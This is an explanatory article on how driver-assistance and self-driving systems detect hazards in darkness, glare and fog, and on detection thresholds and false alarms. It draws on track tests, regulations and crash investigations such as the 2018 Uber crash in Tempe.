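A car can sometimes get a second view without a partner. A car radar's waves are long enough for a plastered wall or the side of a van to act as a mirror. An echo from a hidden cyclist can reach the radar by way of the wall, which makes the cyclist appear to be behind the wall. If the wall's position is known, the software can use this mirror image to calculate the cyclist's true position. The Doppler shift can help pick out a moving cyclist, as it does in direct view.

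Cars on sale already use a simple form of this. Since about 2013, Nissan has offered a system that warns of sudden braking by the vehicle two ahead, using radar signals that pass beneath the vehicle in between. Pedestrians reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, and the signal's indirect path weakens the echo further. The method also needs a suitable surface at the right angle. If the software misjudges that surface, the reflections cause it to detect objects that aren't there.

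Visible light is harder to use because most walls scatter it in all directions, but a camera can pick up changes in shadows on the ground near a corner. In a parking garage test at MIT in 2019, a shadow-detecting system detected an approaching car more than half a second before lidar did. At 20 km/h, an extra half second gives a vehicle about 3 m more to stop. The system needs steady lighting and a shadow in the camera's view, but a child behind an SUV on an overcast morning may cast almost no shadow.

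## How do darkness, glare, fog and dust affect detection, and do extra sensors help?

Darkness, glare, fog and dust can hide a hazard even when no object blocks the view. They affect each kind of sensor differently, which is a major reason for fitting a machine with more than one kind.

### Darkness

On an unlit road, a camera depends on the vehicle's headlights. Their light spreads out, so a surface twice as far away receives a quarter of the light and looks a quarter as bright in each pixel. If the random arrival of light is the main source of noise, the noise falls only by half, so each pixel's contrast-to-noise ratio halves. The object also covers a quarter as many pixels, which halves the benefit of averaging across them. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the overall contrast-to-noise ratio to a quarter under headlights, but only to a half in daylight.

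Low beams also point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers. If a headlight sits 65 cm above the road and its beam drops by 1 cm per metre, the full beam reaches only the lowest 25 cm of a pedestrian 40 m ahead. The beam usually reaches higher on the kerb side.

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they work as well at night as by day. Thermal cameras don't need light either. A pedestrian stands out clearly to them on a cool night, but less so on a hot evening, when the road may be about as warm as the person. Ordinary glass blocks heat radiation, so a thermal camera can't be mounted behind the windscreen.

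### Glare

A camera pixel turns light into electrons and can hold only a limited number. Once it is full, or saturated, more light doesn't change its reading, so detail in that part of the image is lost. Light from a low sun or oncoming headlights also scatters in the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which adds a veil of brightness to other parts of the image.

Suppose each pixel collects 1,000 electrons from the road and 850 from a tyre. The noise is roughly the square root of the count, or 32, so the difference of 150 is 4.7 times the noise. If glare adds 20,000 electrons to every pixel, the noise rises to 145 and the ratio falls to 1.0. Software can subtract the average glare but not the noise. Summed over all the tyre's pixels, the difference would still be about 15 times the noise if the tyre covered 200 pixels, but only 2.5 times if it covered 6.

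Glare does not affect radar, and headlights do not dazzle thermal cameras. A narrow colour filter blocks most sunlight from reaching a lidar's detector, but some sunlight at the lidar's own wavelength gets through, which adds noise and shortens its range.

### Fog, rain and dust

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path, so an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance:

$$C = C_0\,e^{-\beta Z}$$

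Here *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, which doubles the exponent. The table assumes a visibility of 100 m and shows only the losses from fog.

| Distance | Camera contrast left | Lidar echo left | Radar echo left |
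|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% | Nearly all |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | Nearly all |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% | Nearly all |

In the first example of contrast, the tyre at 100 m stood out by more than eight times the noise in clear air. In this fog, it would stand out by less than half the noise. At 50 m it would stand out by nearly four times the noise, but a vehicle on a wet road can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 59 km/h or less.

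Fog also sends light back to the sensor. Headlights produce a bright haze in the camera image, and lidar can register nearby droplets as a surface. Many lidars record several returns from each pulse, so software can discard a weak early return and keep a later one from something solid. But this filter can also delete a faint return from a small object. A dense dust cloud is harder to filter out, because its edge can look like a wall in the lidar data.

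Thermal cameras record wavelengths of about 10 micrometres, similar to the size of many fog droplets, so their range in dense fog may be little longer than an ordinary camera's. They work better in smoke and haze, where the particles are smaller. Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than the droplets and pass through fog almost unaffected, so radar can detect a truck that fog hides from the other sensors. Heavy rain of 25 mm an hour removes roughly 60% of the power of an echo from 200 m, but this shortens the radar's range by only about a fifth because echo strength falls steeply with distance. Radar's coarse resolution still makes a tyre on the road hard to pick out.

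### Gated imaging

A gated camera fires a laser pulse and keeps its shutter closed while light scattered by nearby fog returns. Light takes 333 nanoseconds to travel to an object 50 m away and back, and 667 nanoseconds for one at 100 m. If the shutter opens only between those times, the image excludes laser light scattered straight back by the first 50 m of fog. One pulse returns too little light for an image, so the camera adds up the light from hundreds. It can also measure distance by recording images of overlapping distance ranges and comparing an object's brightness in each.

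The short exposures also reduce glare. Over 500 pulses, the shutter is open for a total of 167 microseconds, so it admits one-sixtieth of the sunlight that a 10-millisecond exposure would. But the laser light still weakens as it crosses the fog twice, and eye-safety rules limit the laser's power.

The gated system ranked first in *Too Tiny to See* partly because of the measure used. Miekkala and colleagues report that standard depth measures, unlike their own, often favour lidar, because its few points are accurate. They average results separately for summer and winter but not for fog alone, so the averages don't show how much gating helps in fog.

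### Raw data, features or finished detections

Sensor fusion can start with raw data, for example by projecting each lidar point into the camera image so that a patch of the scene has both a colour and a distance. This keeps faint evidence but requires precise alignment. A 0.1° misalignment between the two sensors shifts lidar points by almost 7 pixels in the *TruckDrive* camera's image, nearly the full height of the tyre at 100 m. At 110 km/h, a timing error of 50 milliseconds adds a position error of 1.5 m.

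Feature fusion first runs each sensor's data through part of a neural network, then combines the resulting features, often on a bird's-eye-view grid. The network can learn how much weight to give each sensor, but it may weight them poorly in conditions that were rare in training.

A third approach runs a complete detector on each sensor, then merges the detections. Engineers can test each detector separately, and a blinded camera does not corrupt the radar's detections. However, this approach misses objects too faint for any single detector to find.

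Suppose an object's signal is three times the noise in both the camera and radar data, and the detection threshold is four times the noise. Each sensor alone detects the object 16% of the time, and at least one of them detects it 29% of the time. Adding the signals before applying the threshold raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 4.2 and the detection rate to 60%. If glare blinds the camera, so that it contributes only noise, the ratio drops to 2.1 and the detection rate to 3%, compared with 16% for radar alone. Systems that fuse raw data or features therefore need a way to give less weight to a sensor that has stopped working well.

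### When sensors disagree

If only one detector reports an object, the system can accept the report or require another detector to confirm it. Requiring confirmation prevents false alarms but misses more obstacles, as with the two methods that Ramos and colleagues combined.

A better rule accounts for the conditions. Suppose a radar echo alone suggests a 50% chance that a pedestrian is ahead, and the camera detects nothing. If the camera normally detects 95% of pedestrians at that distance and rarely raises false alarms, the lack of a detection lowers the chance to about 5%. If fog cuts the camera's detection rate to 20%, the chance is still 44%, and the car should slow down. The calculation works only if the system has a rough estimate of how well its camera is performing.

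In the two 2026 tests described earlier, removing the cameras' shrunken images and keeping the lidar hardly affected long-range detection on *TruckDrive*, but removing the lidar's speed measurements made a large difference on *AevaScenes*. The value of extra data depends on how much useful detail reaches the network and whether the other sensors already supply it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of fog or glare.

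### Night tests of cars on sale

In track tests at night, darkness degrades the camera's images but doesn't affect any radar. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US insurers' institute IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once. The table gives the average speed reduction for the Honda and Mazda.

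| Car and road lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes | Black clothes, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |

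Neither car slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. IIHS does not know why, but the strips may reflect so much light from the headlights that the image shows a few bright bars instead of a body. The CR-V slowed less for a dummy in white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, so more light on the road did not always help.

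In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars at night at 40 km/h, and none braked or gave a warning in any of the 16 runs. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeats the test with newer versions of the same models, using low beams on an unlit track. The table shows how often each car avoided the pedestrian dummy.

| Car | 2019 | 2025, ordinary clothes | 2025, high-visibility clothes | Average distance at which braking began, ordinary clothes |
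|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8.2 m |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 13.0 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7.9 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.2 m |

The newer cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs (60%) with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. Although these totals are similar, the Accord never reacted to the dummy in high-visibility clothes at night. By day, it avoided the dummy every time in either outfit. The Accord has a radar as well as a camera, but the radar evidently did not make up for the camera's poorer performance in the dark. With only five runs per condition, small differences between cars mean little.

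The Tesla's results also depended on the driver. In every test, the driver released the accelerator within half a second of the warning, which slowed the Tesla through its electric motor. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car never applied its brakes. It hit the dummy twice and missed it three times by 14 to 22 cm. Slowing at 0.2 g, the car needed more than 31 m to stop from 40 km/h, but the warnings came when the dummy was at most 27 m away. So in the three near misses, the dummy must have walked clear while the car was still moving.

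The most recent IIHS ratings look much better. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* presented the institute's first separate night ratings in 2022 and gave the top grade to the Camry and three other vehicles. The current rating combines day and night. *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports the top grade, "good", for the redesigned 2026 CX-5, and *16 Vehicles Qualify for IIHS Crash Test Awards* lists the same grade for the Tesla Model 3 and Cybertruck. For 2026, IIHS requires a "good" pedestrian rating for its highest award. But a combined rating does not show night performance separately, and the dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V that did not respond to reflective strips had earned the second-highest grade in the old night test.

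Evidence from real crashes is older. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) compares nearly 1,500 crashes involving 2017 to 2020 models. Pedestrian braking systems reduced the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial lighting, but made no difference at night on unlit roads.

### What the US rule and Euro NCAP require

FMVSS 127, a US safety standard adopted in 2024, will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The darkness tests are done with low beams and with high beams, and allow no contact with the pedestrian dummy. The obstructed-view test, in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked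 cars, is done only in daylight. An amendment corrected an error in that scenario (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date remains in force while the agency seeks comments, although its press release is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. An industry lawsuit against the rule was on hold when Harris and colleagues wrote in April.

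NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justifies the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary government tests of 2025 models found that they did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. AAA's results were similar, with three of its four cars hitting the dummy at least once at only 40 km/h. But the Camry had a perfect score, so at least one ordinary family car can already handle that scenario. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the delay as unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the same department is hurrying self-driving cars onto the road, although they also rely on automatic braking.

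Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, is voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, but manufacturers compete for its stars. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), in use since January and revised in July, goes further than the US rule on hidden pedestrians. In one test, a child dummy emerges from behind parked vehicles, by day and by night, as the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h. Other tests hide a cyclist, or a crossing car or motorcycle, behind parked vehicles. In a separate night test, an adult dummy walks along an unlit road. A car that slows down but still hits a dummy can earn partial points. The night-time pedestrian tests account for only about 3.4 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, not counting bonus points for robustness.

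Euro NCAP's tests cover bad weather and glare even less. The track must be dry, visibility must exceed 1 km, and test drivers may not head into direct sunlight. Manufacturers can earn points for rain, fog, dirt and low sun by submitting data from real driving showing that the system remains available. Each of these categories is worth only 1 to 2% of the points in the car-to-car tests. Euro NCAP does not require track tests to verify the data, so a five-star car may never have been independently tested in fog.

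### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that disagreement between a camera and radar or lidar makes driving more dangerous because the software can't be sure which is right. Waymo and most other developers of driverless cars combine cameras, lidar and radar because conditions that blind one sensor may leave another working.

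The track tests contradict the strongest versions of both positions, because a second type of sensor neither guaranteed better braking nor prevented good braking. The Forester, whose braking system uses a pair of cameras and no forward radar, easily beat the CR-V and CX-5, which have both a camera and a radar. In 2022, IIHS also tested eight small SUVs in full darkness. The two camera-only cars did about as well as three that combined a camera with radar. But the two best performers, a Toyota and a Ford, had both sensors, as did the Camry that avoided every collision in AAA's tests. A radar-only Volkswagen did as well at night as by day, but its daytime performance was the worst of the eight.

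These comparisons can't isolate the effect of radar, because the cars also differ in their cameras, headlights, software and brakes. A fair test would run the same car with and without radar, using software properly trained for each setup. Tesla's switch wasn't such a test, because the company also changed its software. The published tests also took place at low speed in clear air, mostly with a pedestrian-sized target, so they are weak evidence about fog, sun glare or debris on a motorway.

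Tesla also claims that an image-processing update using "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from its investigation of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, cites this claim, but the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Working from raw sensor readings could plausibly help, because ordinary image processing may discard small differences in brightness. But it can't recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the random noise that glare adds, so Tesla's claim is too strong.

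The argument about ambiguity is weaker still. Removing radar ends the disagreement between sensors but also removes the only warning when the camera misses something. The earlier calculation shows how a system can resolve such a conflict if it has a measure of how well each sensor is working. Musk's concern is justified for systems without one, as the example of the blinded camera showed. The benefit of a second sensor also depends on how often both miss the same hazard. Sensors may often all miss a black tyre in dense fog, because the camera loses contrast, the lidar echo fades and the radar can't separate the tyre from the road, and the only remedy then is to drive more slowly.

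## Why can a machine not react to every faint signal?

A tyre in fog or darkness usually still changes the sensor data a little. A machine could detect more of these hazards by reacting to weaker signals, but noise, shadows and patches of tar also produce weak signals, and do so far more often.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the software gives each frame a score for how strongly it suggests an obstacle, measured in multiples of the noise. On an empty road the scores scatter around 0 in a bell curve. With an obstacle ahead they scatter around a higher value, *d*. When *d* is small the two curves overlap, and no threshold separates them cleanly. If the software reports an obstacle whenever the score exceeds a threshold *T*, then

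$$\text{recall} = \Phi(d-T), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-T)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The table shows this for the tyre from the first section, in daylight and clear air. The tyre's signal is 8.5 times the noise at 100 m, 4.2 times at 200 m and 2.8 times at 300 m. The car drives at 100 km/h and processes ten frames a second.

| Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 km | Frames that reveal the tyre at 100 m | At 200 m | At 300 m |
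|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | 4,900 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 43% |
| 4 | 114 | Over 99.9% | 60% | 12% |
| 4.75 | 4 | Over 99.9% | 31% | 3% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Each combination of object size and distance has its own curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along a curve, and moving to a better curve requires a better sensor, better software or a shorter distance.

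Assuming one score per frame makes detection look easier than it is, because a detector examines thousands of places in each image. With 1,000 independent places, the threshold would have to rise to 6 to keep false alarms at one per million frames. The detector would then detect the tyre at 200 m in only 4% of frames.

### One real obstacle in 10,000 km

Suppose a car meets one real obstacle every 10,000 km. At 100 km/h, that distance takes 100 hours, or 3.6 million frames at 10 frames per second. A detector that wrongly reports an obstacle in one frame per million would raise 3.6 false alarms for each real obstacle, so only 22% of its alarms would be real even if it never missed an obstacle.

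Detection theory gives a rule for when a signal *s* justifies a reaction:

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{obstacle})}{P(s \mid \text{empty road})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, *p* is the chance that a frame contains an obstacle, and the *C*s measure how bad each of the two errors is. If the obstacle is in view for the last 100 m, it appears in 36 frames, so *p* is one in 100,000. A smudge that is ten times as likely to appear when there is a tyre as when the road is empty then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a tyre. Braking for it makes sense only if hitting a tyre is more than 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. Near a school at drop-off time, *p* is much higher for pedestrians, so an equally faint signal can justify slowing down.

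Many systems wait for several detections before they act. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three detections in a row would cut a false-alarm rate of one in a million to one in 10¹⁸. A designer could therefore lower the threshold. At a threshold of 2.33, 1% of empty frames would trigger a detection, but the chance of three in a row would be only one in a million. The tyre at 200 m would pass this three-frame test 92% of the time, compared with 31% for the single-frame test at a threshold of 4.75.

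Waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 6 to 8 m. Longer waits are dangerous. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 delayed emergency braking for one second to guard against false alarms.

The benefit also shrinks when errors persist from frame to frame, as they do with patches of tar. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of carrying over into the next frame, 81% last for three frames, so 2.9 of the original 3.6 remain.

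### A stricter threshold in Berlin

In *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026) trained a YOLO network to find the barriers, cones and striped panels around German roadworks. With the confidence threshold near zero, the network found about 90% of the objects, averaged over the classes. But up to 6% of the detections in some classes were false, and the team worried that these could make a car brake inappropriately, so they raised the threshold to 0.75 for barriers and 0.7 for everything else.

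| Class | Objects in the test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 558 | 0.990 | 0.763 |
| Panel, "pass left" | 379 | 0.992 | 0.745 |
| Panel, "pass right" | 235 | 0.989 | 0.880 |
| Traffic cone | 10 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

Precision came close to 100%, while recall for barriers and "pass left" panels fell from about 90% to about 75%. Wullrich and colleagues say that most of the missed objects were distant and that the network would detect them as the car came closer. They also report that it found all the relevant objects at eleven real construction sites.

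That is a reasonable answer for city traffic, because the system tracks objects up to 50 m away and a car on a dry road needs 28 m to stop from 50 km/h (see the earlier table of stopping distances). From 80 km/h the car needs 57 m, so it may have room to steer around an object that the system finds late, but not to stop. Roadwork panels are also up to 1.3 m tall and designed to be conspicuous. The car would have to get much closer to a flat tyre before the system could detect it easily.

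The precision figures depend on how common roadworks are in the test. Nearly 40% of the test images contained them, far more than on an ordinary drive, which raises the measured precision. But many of the empty images were included because an earlier version of the network had handled them poorly, which makes the test harder.

The team reviewed about 20 hours of driving and added more than 3,200 of these confusing images to the data. In what may be the study's most useful result, raising the share of images without roadworks from 10% to over 60% cut false alarms by more than 80% and misses by 25%. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, so the new data improved the trade-off between them.

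The system also requires repeated detections: five at 50 km/h, three at 80 km/h and two at 100 km/h. The number falls with speed because a faster car gets fewer frames before it reaches the object. A braking system that used this rule would require the least evidence at the speeds where needless braking is most dangerous.

### Why radars discounted stationary objects

Radar software has its own version of the threshold. *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (2023) uses a standard one, the constant-false-alarm-rate detector. In its simplest form, this compares the power in each cell of the radar data with the average of *N* neighbouring cells and reports an echo if it is α times stronger. For random noise, the false-alarm rate is

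$$P = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{N}\right)^{-N}$$

When a detector compares each echo with 16 neighbouring cells and is set to a false-alarm rate of one in a million, an echo must be 22 times as strong as its surroundings to be detected. The threshold adapts to the noise, but a guard rail in the neighbouring cells also raises it, which can hide a tyre beside the rail.

A threshold on signal strength does not filter out bridges and signs, whose echoes are strong and real. Most car radars measure height poorly. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) explains that this makes it hard to tell whether a car could drive under an object or would hit it. The paper cites road data from comma.ai, a developer of driver-assistance software, in which overhead structures caused two of ten automatic braking events where the driver did not intervene.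 Dips in the road can also cause false detections, because the radar beam hits the rising surface ahead.

Radar can use speed to filter out many unwanted echoes. From a car travelling at speed *v*, a stationary object at an angle θ from the direction of travel approaches at *v* cos θ, and *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this relation to separate stationary points from moving ones. Many designers therefore let cruise control ignore all stationary echoes, or at least those from objects the radar has never detected moving. This removes echoes from bridges, signs and guard rails. Under the second rule, a car that brakes to a halt within radar range is still treated as an obstacle, but one that had already stopped when it came into range is ignored. Debris is almost always ignored too, unless it has just fallen off a truck.

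Radar can also miss slow movement. *RadarOSV* (2026) reports that a new radar network labelled pedestrians and slow cars as static when they moved at less than 2 m/s, more often when the radar itself was moving. The network also mistook a roadside structure for a large vehicle, so missed hazards and false alarms both persist in recent research systems.

### Ford's cut-off for stopped cars

Ford's Mustang Mach-E combines radar with a camera, but at high speed its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the cut-off speed as 62 mph (100 km/h), while the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives it as 65 mph. The owner's manual does not mention it. Ford told the NTSB that the car might otherwise mistake signs, overpasses or bridge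 abutments for stopped vehicles, and that sudden braking would affect the traffic around it.

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, was steering and controlling the speed in both crashes. The NTSB blames both primarily on the Ford drivers, who were distracted, and one of whom was also impaired by alcohol. It says the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car contributed to the first crash, in San Antonio.

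Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without the cut-off, but it needs high confidence from radar and camera together. In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the combined system registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from the radar alone, and its confidence was too low to brake. A lower threshold would have helped little, because 0.4 seconds of hard braking takes only about 6 mph off a speed of 72 mph. To slow down much more, the car would have had to brake earlier, probably on fainter evidence.

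The potential gain was large. The NTSB calculates that starting to brake 146 feet (45 m) before a stopped car would cut the impact speed from 74 mph to about 39 mph. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at 76% at the higher speed and below 1% at the lower. FMVSS 127, the coming US braking standard, will require emergency braking systems to avoid stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph, including in darkness.

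Instead of ignoring stationary echoes, a machine can check each one with a camera. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system in which the radar supplies a location and the camera only confirms that something is there. The system braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat, but also in all three without one. The camera check had a recall of 0.994, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.898, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If the scores follow bell curves like those above, a check with these two figures would accept about three-quarters of empty locations.

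The system did better in 33 sessions of ordinary driving. It braked in 29 of them, each time for a real obstacle in its path. But almost every session had an obstacle, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would perform on a motorway with one obstacle every 10,000 km.

### Teslas that braked for nothing

On 16 February 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating the opposite error, unexpected braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers using cruise control and related features reported that their cars had braked at highway speed without warning, often repeatedly on one trip. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, there were 758 complaints.

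NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in July 2024 and closed its unexpected-braking investigation on 29 June 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) covers the announcement on 2 July. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and, including Tesla's own records, 25,900 incidents in total, none of which involved a crash.

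NHTSA gives several reasons for closing the case. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

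The argument about the gap holds for drivers who keep a reasonable distance. If a Tesla slows by 20 mph and the driver behind slows in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 m. At 70 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 31 m, but a driver only 10 m behind would hit the Tesla.

The fall in incidents is weaker evidence. NHTSA notes that complaints rose around the time of news coverage and a recall, so they reflect publicity as well as braking. Some owners may also have stopped reporting a problem they had got used to. The closing document doesn't show how the updates worked. Tesla could have taught the software to recognise harmless scenes better, as the Berlin team did, or raised a threshold, which would make the cars miss more real obstacles.

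The pattern in Tesla's data partly matched the company's removal of radar in mid-2021, and many drivers described sunny roads with shadows. Earlier Teslas with radar also had false alarms, and a customer survey cited by Scholtes and Eckstein lists overhead structures among the causes. Removing the radar may therefore have replaced one source of needless braking with another.

The mild outcome of these incidents supports matching the reaction to the strength of the evidence. Ford's car already does this to some extent, since it needs less certainty to warn the driver than to brake. A driverless car could slow gently while it collects more frames. Braking at 2 m/s² for two seconds would slow it from 100 to 86 km/h and shorten any later emergency stop from 55 to 40 m. But the base rate also limits this approach, because at the threshold of 3 in the first table, the car would slow unnecessarily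 about once every 2 km.

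## Where in the processing are hazards lost?

A system can lose a hazard at a threshold, but also before the detector runs or after the detector has found it. Crash investigations and recall reports give examples from several points in the processing.

### Thin chains and deleted roads

Lidar lines 0.3° apart are 10 cm apart at 20 m, so a level chain 2 cm thick across a driveway at that distance has about a one-in-five chance of being hit by one. A sagging chain crosses some of the lines but returns only a few points from each crossing. In the *TruckDrive* camera's image, the chain would be about 4 pixels thick. Shrinking the image threefold would reduce that to little more than 1 pixel, and coarse grid cells can then blur the chain, as they do with flat tyres.

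Lidar software often deletes the road points next, because they usually far outnumber obstacle points and slow down every later step. A simple program fits a flat plane to the scan and deletes all points within, say, 20 cm of it. That removes a tyre lying flat and most of a person lying down.

Slopes make the problem worse. Suppose the road is level for 50 m and then falls 1 m in every 100 m. At 100 m the real surface is 50 cm below the plane, so the top of a 50 cm box just reaches the plane. The program deletes the top 20 cm of the box as road. If it also discards points far below the plane as stray reflections, the whole box disappears. Programs that fit the ground in small patches cope better with slopes, but a patch can also bend over a low object.

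### Missing labels and slow tracks

A network learns to ignore objects that have no labels, like the ladders described earlier. Missing labels also hide the failure from testers. Suppose a test set contains 100 hazards, but the labellers marked only the 80 they could make out. A detector that finds 76 of those and none of the other 20 has a reported recall of 95% and a true recall of 76%. If a better detector found the other 20 as well, the test would count them as false alarms.

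Detections that pass the threshold still have to form a track. If the tracker accepts an object only after three detections in a row, and the detector finds the object in each frame with an independent probability *p*, the average wait in frames is

$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}$$

If a tracker requires three consecutive detections to confirm an object, and detections are independent from frame to frame, confirmation takes an average of 3.7 frames for an object detected 90% of the time and 14 frames for one detected half the time. At ten frames a second, a car doing 110 km/h travels 11 m before the first object is confirmed and 43 m before the second is.

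The tracker also has to decide whether a new detection belongs to an existing track. If the object moves unexpectedly or seems to change class, the software may start a new track and lose the speed and direction it had estimated.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing class

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

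| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
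| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At a normal walking pace of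 1.4 m/s, she would have moved 3.6 m sideways, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, so her stored positions would have shown that she was crossing.

The braking rules applied later. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. If an emergency required braking beyond these limits, the one-second braking delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The software then braked fully only if that could still prevent the crash.

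The car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment, with the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 23 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was almost 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop, even under the original braking limits, so it could have avoided her by reacting within about a third of a second. Losing her movement history therefore probably mattered more than the one-second delay.

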